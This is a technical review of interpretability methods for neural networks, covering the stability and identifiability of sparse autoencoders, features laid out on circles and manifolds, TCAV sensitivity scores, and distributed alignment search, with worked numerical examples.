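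The unstable features mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from both groups and measured the effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions. Removing stable features did much more damage, even when they removed four times as many unstable features because those were active less often. The automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. Descriptions of stable features more often concerned phrases, grammar or meaning.

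The unstable features differed between runs but spanned similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that each run produces a different set of axes for the same region of activation space. This seems plausible, but the unstable features effectively covered about 60% of the layer's dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of any vector's squared length, so some of the similarity is expected by chance.

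Several groups have tried to make dictionaries more repeatable. Fel and colleagues require each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, or close to one, which keeps it from pointing where there are no data. They first reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres to make this practical. On DINOv2, stability rose from 0.54 to 0.93 with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

Some of that rise may have causes other than the SAE finding better concepts. The new dictionary's directions lie mostly in far fewer dimensions, which tends to raise the cosine between any two of them. The published code outline also starts each direction at a cluster centre, in a fixed order, so runs with the same centres start from the same dictionary.

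The researchers' test with known concepts is more convincing. They made collages of four objects and checked whether some feature indicated when each object was present. The average accuracy was about 95% for their SAEs and 80% to 83% for standard ones. Since each collage used four of between 9 and 20 possible objects, always answering "absent" would have scored between 56% and 80%.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the ones that reappeared most often to initialise a new SAE. After brief training, this SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. This is a reasonable way to get a repeatable dictionary, but repeatability is only a minimum requirement, because a method could make the same mistake on every run. This would happen, for example, if the sparsity penalty always favoured a "blue square" feature.

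### One dictionary with several sets of coefficients

A stable dictionary does not by itself determine which coefficients to use. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can rebuild the data equally well but activate different features on some inputs.

For example, if an image contains a blue square and a red circle, the activation vector is the sum of the vectors for blue, square, red and circle. A blue circle and a red square give the same sum. With the nine-feature dictionary, each description uses two features with coefficients of 1.41, so sparsity doesn't distinguish them.

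Nelson and colleagues rule out such ties with a condition from signal processing called restricted isometry. For a dictionary D and every list of coefficients z with few non-zero entries, it requires

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

for some small δ. In other words, a sparse list of coefficients and the vector it produces must have similar lengths. The colour example breaks this rule, because adding the first pair of features and subtracting the second gives a vector of length zero. Checking every combination in a large dictionary is impossible, so the researchers check only combinations of the patterns that occur in the data. If every image contained a single coloured shape, the problematic combination of four features would never come up.

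They also identify two practical obstacles. ReLU and Top-K SAEs often waste capacity on pairs of features that point in opposite directions, and the encoder may be too simple to find the best coefficients, as in the three-vector example. Their modified SAEs were more stable than standard Top-K SAEs and had lower reconstruction error. One change is to allow negative coefficients, so that a single feature can represent both directions. This suits opposites such as hot and cold, but in the three-vector example it would wrongly represent concepts 1 and 2 as a negative amount of concept 3.

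*Beyond SAEs* (2026) addresses the encoder more directly, with a method that searches for good sparse coefficients for each activation vector before every dictionary update. Across several vision and language models, the dictionaries and coefficients were more consistent between runs than those of existing SAEs. This supports the idea that weak encoders cause part of the instability.

Barez and colleagues seem right to recommend treating SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several. A feature that appears across random seeds and dictionary sizes is decent evidence of some structure in the activations, but a missing feature is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept, because another run or a larger dictionary might contain it.

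### When a feature can separate a concept

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of examples. The concept "starts with S", for instance, is the set of all words that start with S. A feature also defines a set, called its activation region, which contains all the inputs that make its coefficient positive. Asking whether a feature stands for a concept then means comparing the two sets.

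A feature can agree with a concept at three levels. It *detects* the concept if it is active on all of the concept's examples, and *separates* it if it is also inactive on everything else in the data. It *approximates* the concept if the region where it is active also closely fits the concept's region in parts of activation space where there are no data. One can combine several features by counting an input only if all of them are active.

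A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so geometry determines what it can separate. The condition uses the convex hull of a set, the smallest region that contains all its points and every straight line between them. If C is the concept and D is the rest of the data, the conditions are

one feature: Conv(C) ∩ cl(Conv(D)) = ∅

several features: Conv(C) ∩ cl(D) = ∅

Here Conv is the convex hull, ∅ is the empty set, and cl adds any limit points, which makes no difference for a finite set of examples. One feature can separate the concept if the two hulls do not touch. Several features can separate it if no other example lies inside the concept's hull, since each feature can then exclude different examples.

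Suppose a layer has a single dimension for temperature, with cold at 1, mild at 2 and hot at 3. One feature that is active below 1.5 separates "cold". No single feature can separate "mild", because it lies between the other two. Two features can separate it together if one is active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5, because only "mild" activates both, even though each feature covers two temperatures and looks polysemantic by itself. The concept "extreme temperature" (cold or hot) has "mild" inside its convex hull, so no number of features can separate it by being active together. It could still be described as "either of two features is active", but these conditions do not cover such descriptions.

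The conditions also show that detecting whether a concept is present is easier than measuring its strength. In the three-vector example, the reading along d₁ is positive when concept 1 is present, alone or with one other concept, and negative when only concept 2, only concept 3, or both are present. A single feature therefore separates concept 1 in all these cases, although its reading gives the wrong strength when another concept is also present.

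These results concern what suitable weights could achieve, not what training finds. They apply to ReLU SAEs, since whether a Top-K feature is active also depends on how strongly other features respond. Zhang and colleagues tested trained SAEs on artificial data in which one concept was surrounded by others. The best single ReLU feature matched the concept with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.41, while seven features together scored 0.89. So a group of features can describe a concept accurately even if each would look meaningless on its own.

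### Letters in Gemma-2-2B

Zhang and colleagues then compared the two kinds of set in a language model, Gemma-2-2B. They took the activation vectors after layer 12 for 168,964 tokens made up of English letters. The main concepts were the 26 possible first letters, so there is no dispute about which tokens belong to each concept. They examined 36 SAEs, half ReLU and half Top-K, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and a wide range of sparsity.

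For each letter, they looked for features active on at least 70% of its tokens and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. They counted the feature as a match if its region contained at least 70% of the letter's tokens and at least 70% of the region belonged to the letter. Only 5% of the 936 SAE-letter pairs matched. Choosing the feature with the highest F1 instead also gave 5%, so the selection rule does not explain the low match rate.

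In 55% of the pairs, the region contained nearly all of the letter's tokens but was typically 2.7 times as large. The region for B included "getBean" and "listBox", and the extra tokens often had the letter in second place. The features seem to represent something like "this letter is near the start".

A linear classifier identified the first letter with 95.8% accuracy, so the information is present in the activation vectors. The SAEs may have missed a concept the network uses, or the network itself may represent whether a letter is near the start, in which case the features are accurate and the human concept fits poorly. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it compares features with labels, not with what the network does next.

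The mismatch is easy to overlook. A written rule for the B region scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but only 0.55 on the full vocabulary. The sample contained fixed numbers of each kind of token, so the score did not penalise overly broad rules. Shafran and colleagues' tests of feature names, which compared sentences that fit a name with unrelated ones, have a similar weakness.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test in both directions. They assigned each of 1,628 concepts a region as before, then found the smallest human concept that contained at least 70% of that region. Only 0.3% of the concepts led back to themselves, while 37.5% led to a broader concept. The 0.3% sounds worse than it is, because 1,420 of the concepts were two-letter or three-letter beginnings such as "st" and "str", many of which no person would think of as a concept. Among single letters, 6% led back to themselves, which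 is a fairer summary but still low.

In the experiment, Zhang and colleagues also found 7,067 absorbing features, and none had a region inside that of the letter feature it replaced. These features therefore did not simply take over part of a more general one. In one SAE, the S feature missed 682 test tokens, and a single feature for the letters "st" accounted for 306 of them. That feature also responded to tokens such as "estanding", and only 56% of its tokens started with S. Where the two features overlapped, the SAE used the more specific one.

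How features overlap depends strongly on sparsity, as these results for Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 features show:

| | 40 active features | 160 active features | 640 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter's tokens on which only a narrower feature is active | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| How often the letter feature is active when a narrower one is | 41% | 91% | 99% |
| Letters for which the main letter feature covers at least half the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

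With 40 active features, the SAE shows a lot of absorption. With 160, the letter feature is nearly always active alongside the narrower ones, as in a hierarchy. With 640, the main letter feature responds to about nine different letters. A researcher could therefore report that Gemma's features are fragmented, hierarchical or polysemantic, depending only on how many features the SAE allows to be active.

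The match was better when Zhang and colleagues started from the features instead of the human concepts. They paired each feature with the smallest feature whose region contained most of the first feature's region. When the larger feature was active on less than 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs passed a test of whether the smaller feature's concept belonged to the larger one's category, as Reuters and CNN belong to news media. But 87% of the features with a larger partner were paired with one active on more than 10% of tokens, and only 3% of those pairs passed.

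Some pairs of features also had a clear meaning only where they overlapped. One feature responded to forms of the word "add", and another to verbs for arranging and sorting. The tokens that activated both were verbs for adding, inserting, attaching or deleting, and a written rule for them scored an F1 of 0.94. Of 120 pairs that activated together unusually often, 31% had an overlap that a rule could describe well. The study covers isolated tokens, so it provides little evidence about concepts that depend on a whole sentence, and the researchers set the 70% thresholds by hand. Within those limits, people can describe many of the sets that an SAE finds, even though the SAE rarely has a single feature for the sets that people name first.

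## Concepts that need more than one direction

A dictionary may also lack a single feature for a concept because the concept doesn't lie along one direction. The standard example is the days of the week, whose activation vectors in several language models form a circle in calendar order.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The table shows each day's reading along the direction that points to Monday and along a direction turned 13 degrees towards Tuesday.

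| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's direction | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Turned 13 degrees | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.00 | −0.78 | −0.97 | −0.43 | 0.43 |

Monday's direction gives the same reading for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. The second direction gives every day a different reading, but the readings are out of calendar order and the closest are only 0.19 apart. No other single direction gives a larger minimum gap. In the plane containing both directions, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart and their angles give the calendar order.

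Linear classifiers can still detect each day, because only Monday has a reading above 0.8 along Monday's direction, and the same is true of the other six days and their directions. But seven separate detectors leave out the order of the days, which is easy to see in the plane.

### Circular features in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature needs several dimensions. It calls a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a location splits into two simpler features. A feature whose values lie on a circle can't be split this way, because a point's position along one axis always restricts its position along the other.

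The researchers looked for such features by grouping SAE features that pointed in similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three groups formed circles for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups on a score for irreducibility. The researchers could not explain why they found so few other interpretable examples, so it is unclear how common such features are.

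They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 and 10, so finding a circle in a model does not show that the model can calculate with it.

In the two larger models, researchers moved the activation vector at the word "Monday" to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane therefore contains nearly everything about the day that the model needs for this task.

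In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the month circle. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The model combines the two inputs around layer 18, but a circle for the answer appears only in layers 22 to 25. The addition uses other multi-dimensional features, which are circles with periods such as 5 and 10 that suit decimal numbers rather than months.

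Positions between the days on the circle may not represent times of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shifted a day towards its neighbours, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving a day halfway to its neighbour changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

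Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. If they are right, seven overlapping directions in a plane describe the days fairly well, much like the earlier example of three concepts sharing a plane. But weekdays are themselves discrete, and the researchers leave open whether a continuous concept such as colour would behave differently.

### Concepts as subspaces

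If some concepts need more than one direction, an explanation of a class score could use subspaces as its terms. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, did this for image classifiers without using concept labels. They collected activation vectors from many image locations and wrote each as a combination of as few of the others as possible. The vectors in each combination tend to come from the same subspace as the vector they reconstruct, so the vectors can be clustered by subspace. PCA on each cluster then gives a basis for its subspace, and an estimate of the cluster's dimension determines how many components to keep.

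To cover the whole layer, they add one more subspace, containing every direction at right angles to all the concepts. Each activation vector a then splits into parts in exactly one way:

a = a_1 + … + a_n + a_⊥

w · a = w · a_1 + … + w · a_n + w · a_⊥

The second line gives each concept's contribution to the class score. These contributions can be positive or negative, and they add up to the class score minus the bias.

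In the earlier bedroom example, the split between "bed" and "lamp" depended on whether one decomposed the class weights or the activation vector. If the plane they span is treated as one concept, it contributes 4.4 either way, and the remaining direction contributes 1.0. Treating a subspace as one concept therefore avoids an arbitrary split between the directions inside it. The split between different subspaces is still arbitrary unless they are at right angles.

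The decomposition has no residual only because a_⊥ counts as a concept. It is a residual in all but name, and Vielhaben and colleagues measure its size with a completeness score:

η = 1 − |w_⊥|² / |w|²

Here w_⊥ is the part of the class weight vector at right angles to all the concepts. In the bedroom example, η is 1 − 1/6.44 = 0.84. In most of their experiments, the researchers added concepts until η reached 0.5, which leaves half of the squared length unexplained.

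For a ResNet-50 and ten ImageNet classes, reaching 0.5 took an average of 4.8 concepts with about 44 dimensions each, compared with 147 single directions from PCA. There are far fewer concepts, but together they use roughly 210 dimensions, more than the 147 from PCA. A random subspace of that size would contain only about 10% of the squared length in this layer, so the concepts capture directions that matter to the classes.

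The researchers also removed the image regions belonging to each concept, starting with the most relevant. When they required the concept directions to be at right angles, accuracy stopped falling after the first removal, because one concept covered everything relevant. Without this restriction, the method could separate a dog's head from its fur. This further suggests that a rotation is too restrictive for related concepts.

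However, subspaces are harder to name than single directions. The method measures how strongly a concept is present by the length of a_i, ignoring its direction within the subspace. For the weekday plane, this length would show that a weekday is present but not which one. People have to name each concept from the images that activate it most, and for a police van the researchers suggested "windows/livery", "livery", "blue lights", "building" and "tires". The first two names overlap, and a 44-dimensional subspace could contain much more than its top few images show. In the extreme case, a single subspace containing the whole layer would get a perfect completeness score without explaining anything.

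### Covering a curve with many directions

A defender of single directions can reply that enough of them will cover any curve. Suppose a dictionary has evenly spaced directions around a circle and uses only the closest one for each point. The average error is then 18% of the squared length with four directions, 5% with eight, and 0.6% with 24. Two coordinates would describe every point exactly, but both would usually be non-zero, so a sparsity penalty can favour the larger dictionary.

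In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found this kind of tiling in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, the model tracks how many characters the current line contains. The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance, even though a single direction predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. Ten dictionary features cover the curve, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. The two or three features active at any point reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks.

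The ten features and the curve are two descriptions of the same representation. Gurnee and colleagues say the features impose a "complexity tax", because they break one quantity into many pieces with many interactions. But a dictionary finds the features without anyone knowing what to look for, whereas the researchers needed the character counts to plot the curve.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how SAEs divide up such curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. They distinguish three outcomes:

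| Outcome | Features used for the manifold |
|---|---|
| Capture | The same few features at every point, spanning the subspace that contains it |
| Shattering | Different features in different places, with almost no overlap |
| Dilution | Many overlapping features, with no small group sufficient for the whole |

They first trained Top-K SAEs on artificial data built from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best when they used about four features at a time, and did worse with fewer or more. They then trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens of text, using activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For concepts such as colours, temperatures and years, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the concept needed, so on average the SAEs diluted these concepts. Among the features for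 years, some responded to the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, while others responded to the decade.

Tiling may also partly explain why dictionaries are unstable. The tiles on a circle can start anywhere, so two training runs can learn different features for the same circle. This would fit Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features span similar subspaces from run to run.

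To see the whole shape, one has to work out which features belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped features by the similarity of their directions, but features for opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used how often features are active together, after accounting for how common each feature is and for its links to all the others. They counted both unusually frequent and unusually rare joint activity as evidence that features belong together, since features for different parts of a curve are rarely active at the same time. This separated the features for days, colours and temperatures much better than comparing directions did, although the test used only nine features. The researchers describe such grouping as a workaround because features that mix several concepts make it unreliable.

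Tiling a manifold also uses up latents that could represent other concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, simulated an SAE with 100 million features trained on data with one very common manifold and many rarer concepts. The SAE learned only 3 million of the concepts, because adding tiles to the common manifold reduced the loss more than learning another rare concept did.

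This result depends on the loss falling further as the SAE adds tiles. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on shapes whose points varied in distance from the centre, the loss soon stopped falling. Points on the weekday circle in GPT-2 also vary in distance from the centre, so real SAEs may avoid the problem, but the researchers leave the question open.

### Regions with their own directions

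Another approach is to use directions that apply only in one part of the activation space, much as flat maps can cover a globe. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model an activation vector a in region k as

a ≈ μ_k + W_k z

Here μ_k is the centre of the region, the ten columns of W_k are its local directions, and z gives the amount of each. They fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activation vectors from Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B, choosing the centres and directions that made the data most probable.

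One region in Llama covers the word "National". Moving towards its centre makes words such as "Museum" and "Association" more likely, while one of its local directions promotes "League" and "Hockey". Broader concepts extend over several regions. For example, "emotions" includes neighbouring regions for happiness and surprise. Of 670 regions checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. The method therefore still splits many concepts across regions, but it places related regions near each other.

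An explanation has only two main parts, the centre and the local offset. Weighted by length, 96% of the parts were interpretable, compared with 29% for public SAEs. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because people judged its offsets by whether nearby examples had something in common, while a language model judged whether existing descriptions of the SAE features fitted the text. A broad theme for a region is also easier to get right than dozens of specific descriptions.

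A benchmark that changes one piece of information inside the model, such as the continent associated with a place, gives better evidence. These are the accuracies for Gemma-2-2B, in per cent:

| Components used | Continent | Language | Country | Position of a multiple-choice answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 71.7 | 58.9 | 56.1 | 64.9 |
| Centres and local directions | 85.7 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 80.2 |
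| Centres only | 86 | 64 | 59 | 39 |
| Subspace trained for the task | 84.2 | 69.7 | 67.7 | 92.0 |

The centres are enough for facts about places, but the position of an answer depends on the local directions. The researchers fitted the regions to the benchmark's own training data, which may explain part of the regions' lead over the SAEs.

Replacing W_k with W_k Q, for any rotation Q, leaves the model unchanged because (W_k Q)(W_k Q)ᵀ = W_k W_kᵀ. The data therefore determine the local subspace but not the axes within it. Annotators who looked at the strongest examples along these arbitrary axes still rarely answered "no pattern". Szegedy and colleagues similarly saw themes along random directions.

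### When a linear decomposition fails

These cases are all compatible with linear decomposition. The weekday circle lies in a plane, so two directions reproduce it exactly. Engels and colleagues call such features linear in this sense, though not one-dimensional. A decomposition still works if a concept needs two directions, or six. It fails if no fixed subspace isolates the concept, in which case a linear map cannot read the concept however many directions are added.

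A similar distinction applies to detecting a concept with several ReLU features that must all be active. Zhang and colleagues proved that m features can match a smoothly rounded convex region in r dimensions with an error of at most a constant times m^(−2/(r−1)). In two dimensions, doubling the number of features cuts this bound to a quarter. In 11 dimensions, halving it takes 32 times as many features, so the method still works but soon needs very many of them. For a region that isn't convex, such as a ring, some error can remain in the detector however many features one adds, even though the plane contains the ring exactly.

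*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where linear decomposition fails. The researchers trained small recurrent networks to memorise and repeat sequences. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector. The smallest ones, with 48 or 64 neurons, distinguished the positions in the sequence by the size of what they stored instead of by its direction.

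As a simplified example, suppose a network stores two digits along one direction as ten times the first plus the second, so 3 followed by 7 becomes 37. Recovering the 3 requires dividing by ten and rounding down, which no linear map can do. Reading from more directions would not help, because both digits are stored along the same one. The larger networks, with 128 neurons or more, learned a separate subspace for each position, so a shortage of dimensions may lead networks to store information by magnitude.

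## Testing whether a network uses a recovered direction

As Barez and colleagues recount, researchers used linear classifiers between 2016 and 2019 to catalogue a great deal of information inside trained networks. But such a classifier can detect a concept in a layer almost perfectly even if none of the network's later computation depends on that concept. Finding out whether a network uses a direction requires changing the activations and observing the output.

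### Reading, affecting and using

Claims about a direction vary widely in strength. One is that we can use it to *read* a concept from the activations. Another is that changing the activations along it *affects* the output. The strongest is that the network *uses* the direction as that concept, so that in normal operation information about the concept reaches the output through it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a tiny network in which these claims come apart. Its input is a number x, its three hidden neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first neuron plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The output therefore always equals x. If we treat x as the concept, the three neurons compare as follows:

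| Neuron | Value | Weight in the output | Can we read x from it? | Would changing it affect the output? | Does x reach the output through it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | x | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neuron 1 holds a perfect copy of x, but the network ignores it. Neuron 2 is always zero, so it contains no information about x, although changing it could change the output. Neuron 3 contains information about x and also affects the output. We cannot distinguish neuron 1 from neuron 3 using a classifier score alone, or neuron 2 from neuron 3 using a steering experiment alone.

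### The sensitivity score for concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues built concept activation vectors for a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures whether a direction affects a class score. For an image with activation vector a, a concept vector v of length 1 and a class score h, the sensitivity is

S = lim (h(a + εv) − h(a)) / ε = ∇h(a) · v

as the step ε shrinks to zero. This is a directional derivative, the rate at which the class score rises as the activation vector moves along v. The gradient ∇h(a) lists the slope of the score for each neuron.

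The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the sensitivity S is positive. If four zebra images have sensitivities of 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 to "striped", the score is 0.75. Only the signs count, so a concept that raises the class score of every zebra image by a negligible amount gets a TCAV score of 1.

In the layer just before the class scores, the gradient is the class weight vector w for every image. S is then the same for all images, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. In the version of the bedroom example with class weights (0.4, 1.2, 1), the sensitivity to "bed" is 0.4, so "bed" has a TCAV score of 1, even though it dropped out of the interpretable basis decomposition once "lamp" was included.

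Kim and colleagues also use the TCAV score to reject meaningless concept vectors. If both sets of training images are random, swapping them reverses the vector and the sign of every sensitivity, so the scores of such vectors should average about 0.5. A t-test checks whether a concept's average score over the repeated training runs differs from 0.5. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, the test rejected a high score for "dotted" in the class "zebra". With hundreds of training runs, however, even an average of 0.52 might be statistically significant, so a concept can pass the test without being important.

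They also tried TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the answer. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the dataset in which different shares of the captions were wrong. To find out whether each network relied on the pictures or the captions, they measured its accuracy with the captions removed. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable. When 50 people tried to judge from saliency maps, which highlight important pixels, whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, they were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The experiment is good evidence for TCAV because the accuracy test does not depend on the concept vectors. However,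 pictures and captions are much easier to tell apart than beds and lamps.

Sensitivity depends on which classifier produced the vector. In the three-neuron network, the weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1) all recover x exactly. Before the vectors are rescaled to length 1, the output's sensitivities to them are 0, 1 and −1, respectively. The concept can therefore appear to have no effect, a positive effect or a negative one, depending on which perfect classifier is used.

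Yeh and colleagues note a different limitation of TCAV, which shows whether a concept is related to a prediction but not whether the listed concepts are enough to explain it. Their completeness score measures how much of the network's accuracy above chance one can recover from the concept readings alone. If the output depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present, leaving one of those concepts off the list makes the score 0, even when each listed concept matters as much as the missing one.

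### Swapping rotated coordinates

A stricter test is to predict in advance how the output should change. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, developed distributed alignment search (DAS) for this. It compares the network with a causal model, a small program with named intermediate variables that solves the same task. The method works as follows:

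1. Write down the causal model, choose a layer, and decide how many rotated coordinates to give each variable.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and multiply both activation vectors by a rotation R.
3. Replace the variable's coordinates in the base vector with those from the source vector.
4. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the network.
5. In the causal model, give the variable the value it has for the source input, keep everything else from the base input, and compare the two outputs.
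6. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs, adjusting R by gradient descent so that the outputs agree more often. The network's own weights stay fixed.

If P is a diagonal matrix with ones for the swapped coordinates and zeros elsewhere, the new activation vector is

a_new = Rᵀ((I − P) R a_base + P R a_source)

The share of swaps after which the network and the causal model agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short.

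Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes whether two inputs, p and q, are both true. The values of its two hidden neurons are the coordinates of the point (p, q) after a 20-degree rotation, and the network outputs "true" if their sum is above 1.8. If the base input is p = 0, q = 1 and the source input is p = 1, q = 1, taking p from the source makes both p and q true, so the causal model predicts that the output will change to "true".

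| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum minus 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Source input | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Base after swapping neuron 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Base after swapping rotated coordinate 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

Swapping neuron 1 gives the wrong answer. Rotating by −20 degrees turns the base vector into (0, 1) and the source vector into (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network answers "true", as predicted. Someone who tested only neurons would have concluded that the network does not keep p and q separate.

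This is the most direct test so far of whether a rotated representation is readable, because the network itself has to respond to the rotated coordinates as the named variables require. Geiger and colleagues applied it to a small ReLU network that receives four objects and decides whether the first pair matches in the same way as the second (both equal or both unequal). They tried three causal models. These are the swap accuracies for the largest subspaces in a network with 16 neurons per layer, where guessing gives about 0.50:

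| Variables in the causal model | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Groups of neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The first row is strong evidence that layer 1 represents the two equalities in a distributed form. The last row is equally important because it shows that a rotation could not make this network fit every causal model. The comparison with neurons is somewhat biased towards DAS, because the researchers report the best of three runs, measured on the training examples, and searched only groups of neighbouring neurons. Choosing the neurons closest to the learned rotation gave 0.73 in the first row, so the search had missed a better group.

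Even perfect swap accuracy does not establish that the network has computed the variable. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, a language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace with perfect swap accuracy for the variable "the first word implies the second". But a further rotation split this subspace into parts for the identities of the words, with a swap accuracy of up to 0.98. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the subspace passed the test without representing the relation separately. The same check on the equality network gave only 0.51, which suggests that this network had computed whether the objects were equal.

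Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. Swap accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer contains many accidental mechanisms that the search can use. They treat this test as a check that DAS cannot create new behaviour from random structure. But language models have wide layers, so a high swap accuracy is stronger evidence that a network uses the direction if an untrained copy scores much lower.

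DAS also requires a manual search for the right number of coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number together with the rotation.

### Subspaces that work without being used

Makelov and colleagues argue that a swap can succeed through a pathway that the network does not normally use. In their three-neuron network, the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) combines neuron 1, which does not affect the output, with neuron 2, which is normally inactive. A base input of 1 and a source input of 5 produce the hidden vectors (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), whose readings along v are 0.71 and 3.54. Replacing the base reading with the source reading changes the base vector to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if v carried x.

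Neuron 1 makes the two readings different, and neuron 2 turns the difference into a change in the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first part causally disconnected and the second part dormant. Swapping either part alone would not change the output. No input can produce the vector (3, 2, 1), because neuron 2 is always zero without the swap.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should predict "Mary". Earlier work had found that some of its attention heads, which move information between words, write a signal about the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and that later heads read it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction carrying this signal in two places between these sets of heads, the residual stream and an MLP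 layer that earlier work had found to contribute little.

The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. Above 100%, the average preference was reversed.

| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
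| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the MLP direction had a considerable effect, although swapping the entire layer produced none of the intended change. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the direction's disconnected part, which the layer's output weights map to zero. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected, and a search can draw on many of them. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

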